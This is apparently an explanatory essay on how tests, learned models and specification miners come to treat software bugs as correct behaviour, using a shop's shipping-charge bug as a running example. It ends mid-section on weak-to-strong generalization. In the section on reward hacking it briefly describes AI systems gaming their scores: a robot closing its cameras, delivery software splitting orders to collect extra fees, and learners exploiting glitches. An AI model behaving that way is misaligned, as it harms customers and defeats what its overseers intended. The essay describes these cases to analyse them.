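# How learned systems come to treat software bugs as correct behaviour

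## What does it mean for a bug to become the ground truth?

A system has a bug when the way people built it makes it do something other than what it is supposed to do. Engineers often treat an old system's recorded output as the correct answers for a new one. For example, they generate tests by running existing code, train models on a program's logs, and build fast statistical imitations of slow scientific simulations. If the old system has a bug, its recorded output includes wrong answers, and nothing in the record marks them as wrong. The new system then learns those answers, or scores worse for giving the right ones.

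Take a shop with a simple rule: orders of 50 or more ship free, and smaller orders pay 5. The programmer who wrote the checkout code typed "more than 50" by mistake:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The code handles orders of 49 and 51 correctly, but it charges 5 for an order of exactly 50 when it should charge nothing.

The shop then uses a tool to generate tests. The tool runs the function on a few order totals and records each result as the expected value: 5 for an order of 49, 5 for an order of 50, and 0 for an order of 51. All three tests pass because the expected values came from the code being tested. Months later a customer complains, and a programmer fixes the bug by changing `>` to `>=`. The test for an order of 50 now fails with the message "expected 5, got 0". The test has correctly detected a change, but the message treats the old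 result as correct and the fixed one as the error.

The defect can also get into a model. Suppose the shop trains a model on its logs to predict shipping charges, so it can quote prices to customers and flag odd charges. Every logged order of exactly 50 has a charge of 5, so the model learns to predict 5. If 2% of orders total exactly 50, a model that reproduces the defect scores 100% against the logs, while one that learned the shop's real rule scores 98%. Once the programmer fixes the checkout, a monitor that compares live charges with the model's predictions flags every order of exactly 50.

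The test and the model go through the same steps:

1. Someone runs the system.
2. They record its output.
3. They adopt the record as the target.
4. They fit a model to the target, or test a program against it.
5. They reject whatever departs from it.

The problem starts at step 3, when the record becomes the target. Until then it is an accurate account of what happened, since the checkout did charge 5. Once it is used to define correct behaviour, the test rejects the fix. If the programmer trusts the failing test and puts the `>` back, the checkout continues to charge 5 for orders of 50, and the next round of recording collects more of these incorrect charges.

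Let *S(x)* be the correct charge for an order *x* under the rule, and *P(x)* the charge the code produces. Training on the logs means finding a function *f* that minimises the average of some loss *ℓ(f(x), P(x))*, which does not involve *S*. A model equal to *P* has zero loss, while a model equal to *S* is penalised on exactly the orders where the bug makes *P(x)* differ from *S(x)*.

The invented shops have real counterparts. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) describes PANKTI, a tool that observes a program in production and uses what it observes as the expected values for new tests. The model trained on logs also has a close precedent. In *Using a neural network in the software testing process*, Vanmali, Last and Kandel (2002) trained a network to detect faults in a small credit-approval program. Prasetya and Tran (2018) used the same program, which calculates a customer's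 maximum credit from eight facts about them, in *Neural Networks as Artificial Specifications*. They ran it on 500 random inputs out of 224,000 possible ones and trained a small network on the results. Then they tested the network on 21 mutants, which are copies of the program with one small defect added deliberately. One configuration rejected 68% of the mutants' wrong outputs. With a lenient comparison, it rejected only about 2% of the correct program's outputs.

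That success depended on having the correct program to train on. The original program refuses credit to everyone under 18, but one of the mutants refuses it to everyone under 25. If Prasetya and Tran had collected their 500 runs from that mutant, the same procedure would have pushed the network towards predicting zero credit for a 20-year-old, and the correct program's offer would have looked like the fault. They note that a disagreement between a program and its network may come from an error in the program's current run, an error in the runs used for training, or inaccuracy in the network. They count the second kind as useful because it exposes an error, though one that takes more effort to track down. This seems right, but it only helps once somebody has changed the program, because until then the program and network share the defect and agree, which gives no one a reason to look for it.

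### The oracle problem

Software testers have worried for almost fifty years about where correct answers come from. A *specification* is a statement of what a system should do, such as the shop's one-sentence rule. An *implementation* is the code meant to carry it out. A *test oracle* is whatever is used to judge whether an output is correct, and it can be a specification, a person, an expected value in a test or another program. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner recalls learning that testing meant comparing results with expected results, which a reference program would generate for automated tests. This works well if the reference program is correct.

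The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described programs that no one can test against known answers, because people write them to find those answers. Weyuker also observed that testing and learning are inverse processes. A tester starts from a program and looks for input-output pairs that characterise it, while a learner starts from the pairs and derives a program that fits them. On Weyuker's definition, a set of pairs is adequate only if the program inferred from it is equivalent to both the program under test and the specification. No set of pairs can meet this standard for the shop, because the code and the rule disagree about orders of 50.

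*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317, concerned oracles taken from formal specifications. Another 245 concerned oracles derived from other sources, such as documentation, program runs or an earlier version of the software. Testers use these derived oracles when they have no usable specification. This happens often, because a specification may not exist, and if it does, it goes out of date quickly.

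The survey formally defines a test oracle *D* as a function that takes a test, meaning an input together with the system's response, and returns true or false. *D* can be partial, leaving some tests undecided. The survey defines the ground truth *G* as an oracle that covers every test and always gives the right answer. It calls *D* *sound* if everything *D* accepts is right, and *complete* if *D* accepts everything that is right. The shop's recorded test is neither sound nor complete. For an order of 50, it accepts a charge of 5, which *G* rejects, and rejects a charge of 0, which *G* accepts.

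Barr and colleagues admit that nobody can know *G* except in trivial cases. People who train and evaluate models use "ground truth" more loosely, for whatever answers the training or evaluation treats as correct. A bug can become the ground truth in this looser sense.

The word "bug" poses a similar difficulty. *What is a "bug"?* (2024) points out that software rarely comes with a full specification, so the developer's intention stays implicit or only partly documented, and researchers use proxies for it. In research on automatic program repair, for instance, a bug corresponds to a failing test and counts as fixed when the test passes. By that convention, the shop's code had no bug while it was overcharging customers, and the programmer introduced one by correcting it.

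### Tests that record what the code does

Some programmers deliberately write tests that record what existing code currently does. Michael Feathers (2002) described "test coverings", sets of tests that hold the code's behaviour fixed while a programmer works on it. In his 2004 book, *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, he called tests that describe what a piece of code actually does *characterization tests*.

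In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers shows how to write a characterization test for a badly written function that seems to strip formatting tags from text. The programmer writes a test named "x" with a dummy expected value and runs it. The test fails, and the failure message contains the function's real output. The programmer pastes that output into the test as the new expected value and gives the test a better name. If the programmer did the same for the shop's checkout, the output for an order of 50 would be 5, and 5 would become the expected value.

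Feathers admits that this looks a lot like cheating, and defends it well. Someone who wants to reorganise code without changing its behaviour needs to know at once when the behaviour has changed, whether or not it was right before. It is also often unclear whether the behaviour was right. For example, Feathers's function turns the text "<>" into nothing, which could be a bug, depending on what the function is for. Feathers once fixed a bug and then heard from users who had relied on it. Such reliance is one reason people sometimes preserve bugs knowingly.

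A characterization test is sound practice as long as everyone remembers that it records what the code does, which may not be what it should do. But a finished test looks the same whether its expected value came from a requirement or was pasted from the code's output. Unless someone left a note, a programmer who finds "expected 5" in a test file two years later can't tell which.

Feathers's tests are a kind of *regression test*, which fails when existing behaviour changes. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) distinguishes regression tests from conformance tests, which check behaviour against an outside requirement, and gives an example of confusing the two. A function must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original, but the programmer has written it to sort the original. A test derived from that code preserves the bug that a conformance test should reveal.

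Automatic test generators have mostly produced regression tests, because regression tests need no specification. *TOGA* (2021) shows a typical result from EvoSuite, a widely used generator for Java. In its example, a stack (a list whose items are added and removed at one end) has a faulty removal operation, so it still holds an item when it should be empty. EvoSuite runs the code, finds the stack non-empty, and writes a test that passes only if it is non-empty. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) states that such test suites detect later changes in behaviour but cannot reveal faults already in the current version.

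A test generator that keeps only tests that pass on the current version of a program cannot catch a bug in that version, because it discards any test that reveals the bug by failing. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this the "Regression Only Trap". The current version's behaviour, including any bugs, becomes the ground truth for every later version.

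Harman and colleagues classify a test by whether it passes on a given version of a program and whether it *should* pass. Before the fix, the shop's test on an order of 50 passes when it should fail, which is a false negative. After the fix, the unchanged test fails when it should pass, which is a false positive. The test still has some value, because it would rightly fail if a later change made the charge 7. They call a test *weakly hardening* if it passes now and would correctly catch at least one possible future bug, and *strongly hardening* if it is also right to pass now. The shop's test is only weakly hardening, because it passes before the fix when it should fail.

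Harman and colleagues' own example of a weak test is milder. A new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers, but the test also passes if the list is missing altogether. That test would still pass after the bug was fixed, whereas the shop's test would fail. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls a test *fault-enforcing* if it passes on defective code and fails once someone fixes it, and finds that language models write such tests. A *fault-revealing* test fails on the defective code and passes once it is fixed. For the shop, such a test would expect a charge of 0 on an order of 50.

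All of these definitions assume that someone can say what the right answer is. Harman and colleagues assume agreement about what a program should do, but they note that engineers may disagree, in which case there is no single ground truth. If the shop's owner remembers the rule as "50 or more" and the accountant remembers "over 50", only one of them will think the code has a defect.

### Label noise and reward hacking

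Copying a defect differs from learning from noisy labels, which are recorded answers that contain random mistakes. Suppose the checkout code is correct but a clerk types the charges into the log by hand and gets one in twenty wrong. Out of 1,000 orders of exactly 50, about 950 records show the right charge of 0. A model that predicts the most common answer gets it right, and more records make that even more likely. If the defect is in the code, all 1,000 records show 5, and another 10,000 would too. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) deals with identifying test cases that have unreliable labels when an oracle is learned from people's answers. One natural way to find them is to look for answers that conflict with the answers to similar cases, but this would not reveal the defect, because the shop's records for orders of 50 all agree.

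*Reward hacking* is a different problem, though it also stems from a flawed standard of success. It happens when a system that learns by trial and error does well by the score it receives but badly by the goal the score was meant to stand for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess and closes its cameras. In the shop, software that arranges deliveries and earns reward for each shipping fee it collects might learn to split an order of 80 into two orders of 40. The customer would then pay 10 for shipping that should have been free, and the shop would have to send two parcels. This could happen even if the checkout code were entirely correct and the old logs contained no split orders, because the software finds the trick by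 searching for a higher score.

Some cases of reward hacking involve bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the learner exploits a glitch in its environment to get around the task, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. In the glitch cases, the learner uses the bug to get a higher score. By contrast, a model trained on the shop's logs reproduces the bug because it is in the answers the model has to match, so the model doesn't need to search for it.

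According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), one sign of reward hacking is that the score rises while an independent assessment of performance falls, although an exploit can also be present from the start. Training on the shop's logs would give little warning of this kind. The log matches the rule on 98% of orders, so for most of the training, the model's agreement with the log and its agreement with the rule improve together. The two measures diverge only on orders of exactly 50.

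The formal definition of a hackable reward does not separate the two problems either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) quotes Skalse and colleagues' definition, under which a true reward and its stand-in are hackable if one way of behaving scores strictly higher than another on the stand-in but strictly lower on the true reward. Suppose the true reward is agreement with the shop's rule and the stand-in is agreement with its logs. Charging 5 on an order of 50 then scores higher than charging 0 on the stand-in and lower on the true reward, so the definition is met even though nothing has been exploited. The two problems differ in where the bad behaviour comes from, and this affects what a check can find. Comparing new behaviour with past records would flag the split orders as unusual but would pass the charge of 5 every time.

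## Can observed behaviour alone show what was intended?

Suppose a newcomer to the shop has the logs and can run the checkout, but has never heard the shipping rule. The checkout charges 5 for shipping on orders of exactly 50. The shop may have meant shipping to be free on orders of 50 or more, in which case the code has a bug, or only on orders above 50, in which case the code is correct. Both explanations predict a charge of 5 for every order up to and including 50, and 0 for every larger order.

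More records do not help. Suppose the newcomer starts out thinking the bug three times as likely, because shops tend to advertise free shipping "from" a round number. By Bayes' rule, each new record multiplies those odds by the probability of the record under the first explanation, divided by its probability under the second. Both probabilities are 1, so after a million records the odds are still three to one. Running the code on every possible order would not change them either. This differs from an ordinary shortage of data. If the logs contained no orders of exactly 50, a test order would show what the code does with them, but no test order can show what the shop wanted.

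Statisticians call a quantity *unidentifiable* when different values of it would produce exactly the same data. Here the logs show the code's behaviour *P*, which results from carrying out some rule *S* with some defect *d*. For any *S*, some *d* would produce *P*. Even the rule "every order is charged 5" fits the logs if the code has a defect that waives the fee for orders above 50.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

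Artificial intelligence researchers ran into this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring what people want from what they do. They represent what a person wants as a *reward function*, which gives every action in every situation a number, higher for better actions. Most methods assume that the person always picks the best action, or usually does, with some random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

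They model a person as two parts. The reward function *R* represents the person's goals, and the *planner* *p* turns those goals into behaviour, with all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is a *policy* π, which specifies the action the person takes in each situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. In the shop, a situation is an order total and an action is a charge. The reward function scores charges by the shop's rule, and the planner is the whole process that turned that rule into running code, including typing errors.

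Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and would learn nothing by watching for longer. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Observed behaviour therefore rules out no goal. It also constrains the planner very little, since it rules out only planners that do not produce π for any reward function.

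A wrong guess about the reward function can lead to high *regret*, which is the gap between the best result someone could have got, by the true reward function, and the result they did get. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. It implies that whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some reward function that hasn't been ruled out would give it at least half of the largest possible regret. So no course of action, however cautious, is tolerable under every goal.

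### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A planner that ignores its input looks like the sort of contrivance this preference should remove. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it survives. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and they construct three "degenerate" pairs:

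- The planner always produces π, and the reward is zero for everything. The shop wants nothing in particular, and the code charges what it charges.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The shop wanted exactly the charges the code makes.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the one above. The shop wanted anything but these charges, and its programmer got every one of them wrong.

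Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy π with a few more lines of program, so its complexity *K* is at most *K*(π) plus a small constant. Any compatible pair (*p*, *R*) already contains a description of π, since applying *p* to *R* yields π, so *K*(π) is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) plus another small constant. A degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than any other compatible pair, including the true one.

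The true pair of planner *p* and reward function *R* can be altered in a similar way. Let −*p* be the planner that, given any reward function, acts as *p* would given its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. A preference for simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite but reliably acts against that want.

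Program length, however, depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside and consider those in which operations like negation are short to write, which seems fair. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and conclude that these don't make the inference possible either. Limiting only the complexity of the goal, or only that of the planner, fails because a degenerate pair can put all its complexity in the other half.

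The second degenerate pair matters most for software because it amounts to claiming that the program has no bugs. In the shop example, the rule "free above 50" explains the logs by itself, while "free from 50" also needs a description of the bug. Anyone who prefers the shorter explanation will conclude that the checkout is correct. For the same reason, they would accept most systematic defects, which appear every time the same conditions occur, as correct behaviour.

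Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, with informal support, that any pair a person would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and errors would have to specify the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle what counts as an error, but people disagree about that across and within cultures, and sometimes contradict their own earlier answers.

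This conjecture is the weaker half of the case. Showing that human goals are complicated does not show that they are more complicated than human behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces what a person does may work by representing what the person wants, in which case the true pair would be about as simple as any other. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and there is a degenerate split there too, in which the whole history of the universe is the starting condition and the laws do nothing. Few people conclude from this that physicists can't find laws by preferring simple ones.

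The objection is a good one against the conjecture, but it does not undermine the two-step argument or the one about minus signs. Even if the true pair were the simplest, it would be simpler than the degenerate pairs by only a small fixed amount, and more observation would not widen the gap. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because predicting every event achieves most of what physics is for, whereas someone who can predict every charge the checkout makes still doesn't know whether to refund the customer. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the same distinction for people. An observer may assign someone preferences to predict their behaviour or to find out what would satisfy them, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

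### What extra assumptions can do

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs, not drawn from the observations, about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. People have them, since they judge each other to be irrational all the time and often agree. The newcomer's three-to-one odds came from an assumption of this kind. Another would be that programmers often type `>` when they mean `>=`. Experience of other shops can support such assumptions, but only if somebody in those shops knew the rule.

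Looking inside the system can also help, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call his bet or fold. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds both of the missing tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, in order to flatter him, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites, but in this hand both lead her to call.

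Now suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone reading the code could tell which goal she has, provided the names in it mean what they appear to mean. Similarly, a programmer looking for the shop's rule might find a constant called `FREE_FROM`, which would point to the bug, or one called `PAY_UP_TO`, which would suggest there isn't one. But such a name is the programmer's note about what the code is for, so it is a small piece of specification and may be wrong.

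### The model of error

Three years before that theorem, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion less formally in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

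He argues that if the purpose of inferring an expert's goals is only to match the expert's performance, a machine can copy the expert, and a more accurate model is better. But accuracy is the wrong standard if the machine is meant to do better, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the expert's mistakes. The machine has to separate the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard, which requires a model of the person's errors. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he writes. To do better than the checkout, the shop's model would have to identify the charge of 5 on an order of 50 as the one in the log to discard.

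Christiano notes that the error models in use were very simple and mostly treated mistakes as random noise. Such a model can give worse results than no model. Suppose the newcomer assumes that the checkout follows the shop's rule but makes random errors on 5% of orders. If shipping is free on orders of 50 or more, a charge of 5 on an order of 50 is an error and has probability 0.05. If shipping is free only above 50, the same charge is correct and has probability 0.95. Each such record multiplies the odds in favour of "free above 50" by 19, so ten multiply them by about six trillion. The newcomer began by leaning towards the truth but ends up almost certain of the wrong rule, because the error model allows only for random mistakes and this one happens every time.

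Christiano describes human decisions as the product of tangled processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He doubts that specifying how people depart from their goals would be any easier than completely modelling their behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't solve this problem, because it trains a model to predict behaviour, and predicting a decision doesn't separate its good part from its bad part.

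Christiano himself replies that people behave nearly rationally in narrow domains, so a simple error model is close enough there. He thinks this could work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Armstrong and Mindermann see options between assuming noisy rationality and assuming nothing. They point to an early attempt that starts with a planner close to noisily rational and then adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that when a preference is unclear, a machine could fall back on a rule such as leaving the person as much freedom to act as possible. In the shop, that might mean asking the owner about orders of 50 before charging for them.

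The obvious remedy is to ask the owner, and Christiano's picture of the approach includes clarifying questions. Asking works well when the answer is a short rule that somebody remembers. It doesn't remove the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the owner may say "over 50" but mean "50 or more". Still, a person's answer and a programmer's typing error have different causes, so they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. One question to the owner is therefore more useful than another million log entries.

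Both arguments show that inferring intentions depends on assumptions, but this doesn't make it hopeless in practice. For software, some fairly modest assumptions let us infer a great deal.

### Taking the common pattern as the rule

Software engineers also have reason to infer intentions, because tools that check programs need rules to check them against. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus proposed recovering these rules from *traces*, which are records of the calls a running program makes. For example, a server that accepts network connections should create a socket (its end of a connection), prepare it, accept and serve connections, and then close it. Given enough traces, their tool builds a diagram of the permitted sequences of calls.

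Ammons and colleagues' first attempts to define the task face the identification problem. Let *C* be the set of correct traces, and suppose the tool receives traces that aren't labelled as correct or incorrect. Since traces may contain bugs, any collection of traces could occur whatever *C* is. They conclude that the tool has "no basis" for choosing one specification over another. To get further they had to add an assumption, and they chose to assume that correct traces are common and incorrect ones rare. Their project page, *Specification Mining*, shortens this to "Common behavior is correct behavior." In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, which the traces cannot confirm.

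A year earlier, Engler, Chen and colleagues had applied much the same assumption to source code in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, without running the code. They looked for rules that programmers seemed to believe in, and some of those beliefs could be inferred with certainty. For example, one piece of Linux code checked whether a pointer was null (pointed at nothing) and, if it was, printed a message using the data it pointed at. The check implies that the pointer is null and the message implies that it isn't, so the code must contain an error, whatever the programmer intended. This method avoids the identification problem, but only when code contradicts itself, which the shop's code never does. Even then, the contradiction doesn't show which side to change.

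Other beliefs are only probable. Programs use a *lock* to stop two activities from changing the same data at once, but often nobody has recorded which lock protects which variable. Engler and colleagues count how often the code uses a variable while holding a given lock, and rank the exceptions by

*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of uses, *e* is the number that follow the supposed rule, and *p*₀ is usually 0.9. In their small illustration, the code holds the lock for three of the four uses of one variable, which gives a *z* of −1, and for one of the three uses of another, which gives about −3.3. The lone exception for the first variable therefore ranks higher as a probable bug. If 999 uses out of 1,000 follow the rule, *z* is about 10.4, and the one exception goes near the top of the list.

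The method misses errors that are more common than correct use. If the code omits the lock in 999 places and takes it in one, the same formula gives a *z* of about −95, and the tool puts the 999 real errors at the bottom of a list that people read from the top and abandon when false alarms become too frequent. If the code omits the lock in all 1,000 places, no use of the variable suggests that the lock matters. If all 1,000 uses follow some other incorrect pattern, that pattern gets the highest score and the tool has no exceptions to report. Engler and colleagues remark that for finding bugs "perfect fits are relatively uninteresting", and they defend their assumption by saying that "Programmers are usually right." The assumption worked well in Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system, where their checkers found hundreds of errors, many of which led to corrections.

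Part of the reason is that a large operating system contains thousands of separate decisions by many people, while every charge in the shop's log for an order of 50 comes from a single decision in one line of code. If a chain had twenty branches and each wrote its own checkout, a single branch with the bug would stand out, but the bug would go unnoticed if all twenty had copied the faulty line from one template.

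A miner can miss a rule when violations are not rare. Ammons and colleagues ran programs that use the cut-and-paste mechanism of the X11 window system and tried to recover the rule that a program claiming ownership of the selected text must pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim. The X11 manual states this rule in English. The miner couldn't find it when it learned from all the programs together, because the sample was small and several programs broke the rule.

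The researchers then had an expert approve a first specification mined from one program, and the tool checked the remaining programs against it one at a time. Whenever a program failed, the expert decided whether the specification was too narrow or the program had broken the rule. The final specification matched the manual closely, and the expert had to inspect only 12 of the 16 traces. Five programs had violated the rule. Two of them had bugs, and the other three were using the mechanism for purposes that the manual had not considered. So a departure from the common pattern may be deliberate, and in this experiment a person with the manual had to decide whether it was.

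### Properties that held in every run

Daikon, another well-known tool, infers *invariants*, which are properties that hold whenever a program reaches a certain point (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001, *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*). It tests a long list of candidates, such as "x is never zero" or "y is always greater than x", against values recorded while the program runs. It drops a candidate at the first counterexample and reports the remaining ones that have been tested on enough values. When Ernst and colleagues ran a textbook program that adds up the numbers in a list, Daikon recovered the purpose stated in the textbook, that the result equals the sum of the list. It also reported that the list always had between 7 and 13 items, which was true only because the researchers had made their test lists that long.

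Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) write in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* that what Daikon reports reflects the program's goal, its implementation and the inputs it happened to receive. Daikon's output doesn't separate the three. For a small program that manages a stack, Daikon reported that no item on the stack was ever null. The program allows null items, but the tests had never added one.

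Daikon can also look for properties that hold under a condition that someone supplies. If the shop asks about orders of 50 or more, the true rule, "the charge is 0", is among the candidates, but the first order of exactly 50 eliminates it. If the shop asks about orders of 50 or less, Daikon finds that the charge is always 5 and reports the bug as an invariant. Ernst and colleagues passed Daikon's findings for some Java programs to a tool that tries to prove such properties from the code, and it could prove over 95% of them. But a proof would not expose the bug, because "orders of 50 or less pay 5" is true of the faulty code.

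Rare defects affect Daikon differently from Engler's ranking method. If an otherwise correct checkout once charged 5 on an order of 80 after a network failure, Engler's method would find the 999 cases that agree and flag the odd one. Daikon would discard the property "orders of 50 or more are free" without explaining why. It can still expose the failure if its training runs took place beforehand, because the new charge then violates a property that had always held. The 2007 paper lists several projects that look for bugs by comparing training runs with later ones. A defect that was present all along appears in both sets of runs, so the comparison doesn't reveal it.

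Another option is to trust only part of a program and use it to judge the rest. *Training Binary Classifiers as Data Structure Invariants*, by Molina, Degiovanni and colleagues, trains a neural network to tell valid data structures from invalid ones. The user names a few routines to trust, such as the one that adds an item to a list, and the tool runs them to produce valid examples. It makes invalid examples by changing values in the valid ones to get structures that the trusted routines have not produced. The classifiers were considerably more accurate than Daikon's invariants, and they helped a test generator catch bugs that it missed when using Daikon's invariants.

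This arrangement can reveal a fault in the routine that *removes* items, because that routine had no part in producing the examples. But if the trusted routine is faulty, the labels are wrong. Suppose it always records a list's length as one less than the true number of items. Every example labelled valid then has the wrong length, and when the tool changes a length to make an invalid example, it will sometimes choose the correct one. The network would learn to accept the damaged lists, and some examples would teach it to reject correct ones.

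## When does a learner copy a defect, and when does it average it away?

So far the shop's checkout has charged 5 on every order of exactly 50. Many real defects are less regular. Suppose the shop runs its checkout on five servers, and a programmer has fixed the bug on four of them. One in five orders of 50 still goes to the fifth server and is charged 5. The log records the total and the charge but not the server, so a model trained on the log can't predict which orders of 50 will be charged. The defect is now *intermittent*, meaning that it appears only some of the time under conditions the learner can't tell apart.

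What the model learns from this log depends on its loss, the formula that scores its errors during training.

### One log, three losses

Let *c* be the correct value, *d* the size of the defect, and *p* the share of records under these conditions that contain it. A logged value is then *c* with probability 1 − *p* and *c* + *d* with probability *p*. In the shop, *c* = 0, *d* = 5 and *p* = 0.2. Assume plenty of data and a model flexible enough to predict any charge for an order of 50.

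Many models that predict numbers minimise squared error. If such a model predicts *y*, its average loss is

(1 − *p*)(*y* − *c*)² + *p*(*y* − *c* − *d*)²

The slope of this expression, 2(*y* − *c* − *pd*), is zero when *y* = *c* + *pd*, so the model predicts the correct value plus *pd*. In the shop that is a charge of 1, which no server has ever made. The model's average loss is 4, while a model that predicted the correct charge of 0 would have a loss of 5. Squared error reduces a defect's effect on the prediction but never quite removes it, and a rare defect can shift the prediction as much as a common one if it is large enough. A charge of 500 on one order in 500 would also raise the prediction by 1.

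With absolute error, the average loss is

(1 − *p*)|*y* − *c*| + *p*|*y* − *c* − *d*|

Moving the prediction one unit from *c* towards the faulty value adds 1 − *p* to the loss and subtracts *p*, so it reduces the loss only if *p* is more than a half. The best prediction is therefore the median of the recorded values, which is the correct value when *p* is below a half and the faulty one when *p* is above it. At exactly a half, every value between the two gives the same loss. The model of the shop predicts 0, and it would still predict 0 if the fifth server charged 5,000.

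Language models and most classifiers predict probabilities instead of a single value. They usually minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever the record shows. If the model gives the faulty value a probability *q*, its average loss is

−(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) − *p* ln *q*

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model gives a charge of 0 a probability of 80% and a charge of 5 a probability of 20%. The quote a customer sees depends on how the software picks an answer. If it draws one at random according to the probabilities, 20% of quotes are wrong on average, and the chance of at least one wrong quote in five draws is 67%. If it always picks the most probable answer, the defect disappears, as it does with absolute error.

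Picking the most probable answer is less safe when several different answers are correct. Suppose a model gives a faulty line of code a probability of 40% and gives 20% to each of three correct lines that do the same thing. The model writes correct code 60% of the time if it samples from these probabilities, but it always writes the bug if it picks the most probable line.

The table shows what each kind of model predicts for an order of 50 as the defect becomes more common.

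| Share of faulty records (*p*) | Squared error | Absolute error | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 20% chance of 5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 60% chance of 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% chance of 5 |

The bottom row shows the original bug, before anyone fixed a server. All three models copy it in full, so changing the loss does not affect whether a model copies a systematic defect.

### More data and more detail

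Suppose the log also contains random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The average of *n* records then has a random error of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 records and 0.01 for 10,000. The term *pd* does not depend on *n*, so more data only gives the model a more precise estimate of *c* + *pd*, which is still the wrong number.

Random errors cancel only if they go in both directions. If the clerk who got one charge in twenty wrong always typed 5 instead of 0, the squared-error prediction would be 0.25 too high no matter how many orders there were. The median would still be right, but more data helps it only when the correct value is in the majority. With 101 records, the median is faulty about 2% of the time if the defect appears in 40% of cases, and about 98% of the time if it appears in 60%.

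More detail can have a different effect from more data. If the shop adds the server number to its log, *p* becomes 1 on the fifth server and 0 on the others. A model given the server number will then copy the fault, predicting 5 for the fifth server under any of the three losses. The extra column would also help a programmer find the fault.

Less detail can have the opposite effect. A model might be trained on the original checkout, where every order of exactly 50 pays 5, but with totals rounded down to the nearest 10. If a tenth of the orders from 50 up to 60 are for exactly 50, *p* is 0.1 for this group. With absolute error, the model predicts free shipping for the whole group, which is the shop's actual rule. With squared error, it predicts 0.5, and its average squared error against the rule is 0.25 for the group, compared with 2.5 for the checkout. The model is closer to the rule than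 the program it learned from because it is too coarse to copy the bug. If the shop had meant to charge for orders of exactly 50, the model would lose that real exception too, because nothing in the training distinguishes an exception from a bug.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether language models copy the errors of the models that teach them. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then used those labels, mistakes included, to train a much larger model that had already learned from a great deal of other text. They reasoned that with unlimited data, the larger model should imitate the small one perfectly. This matches the bottom row of the table, because a fixed model makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input.

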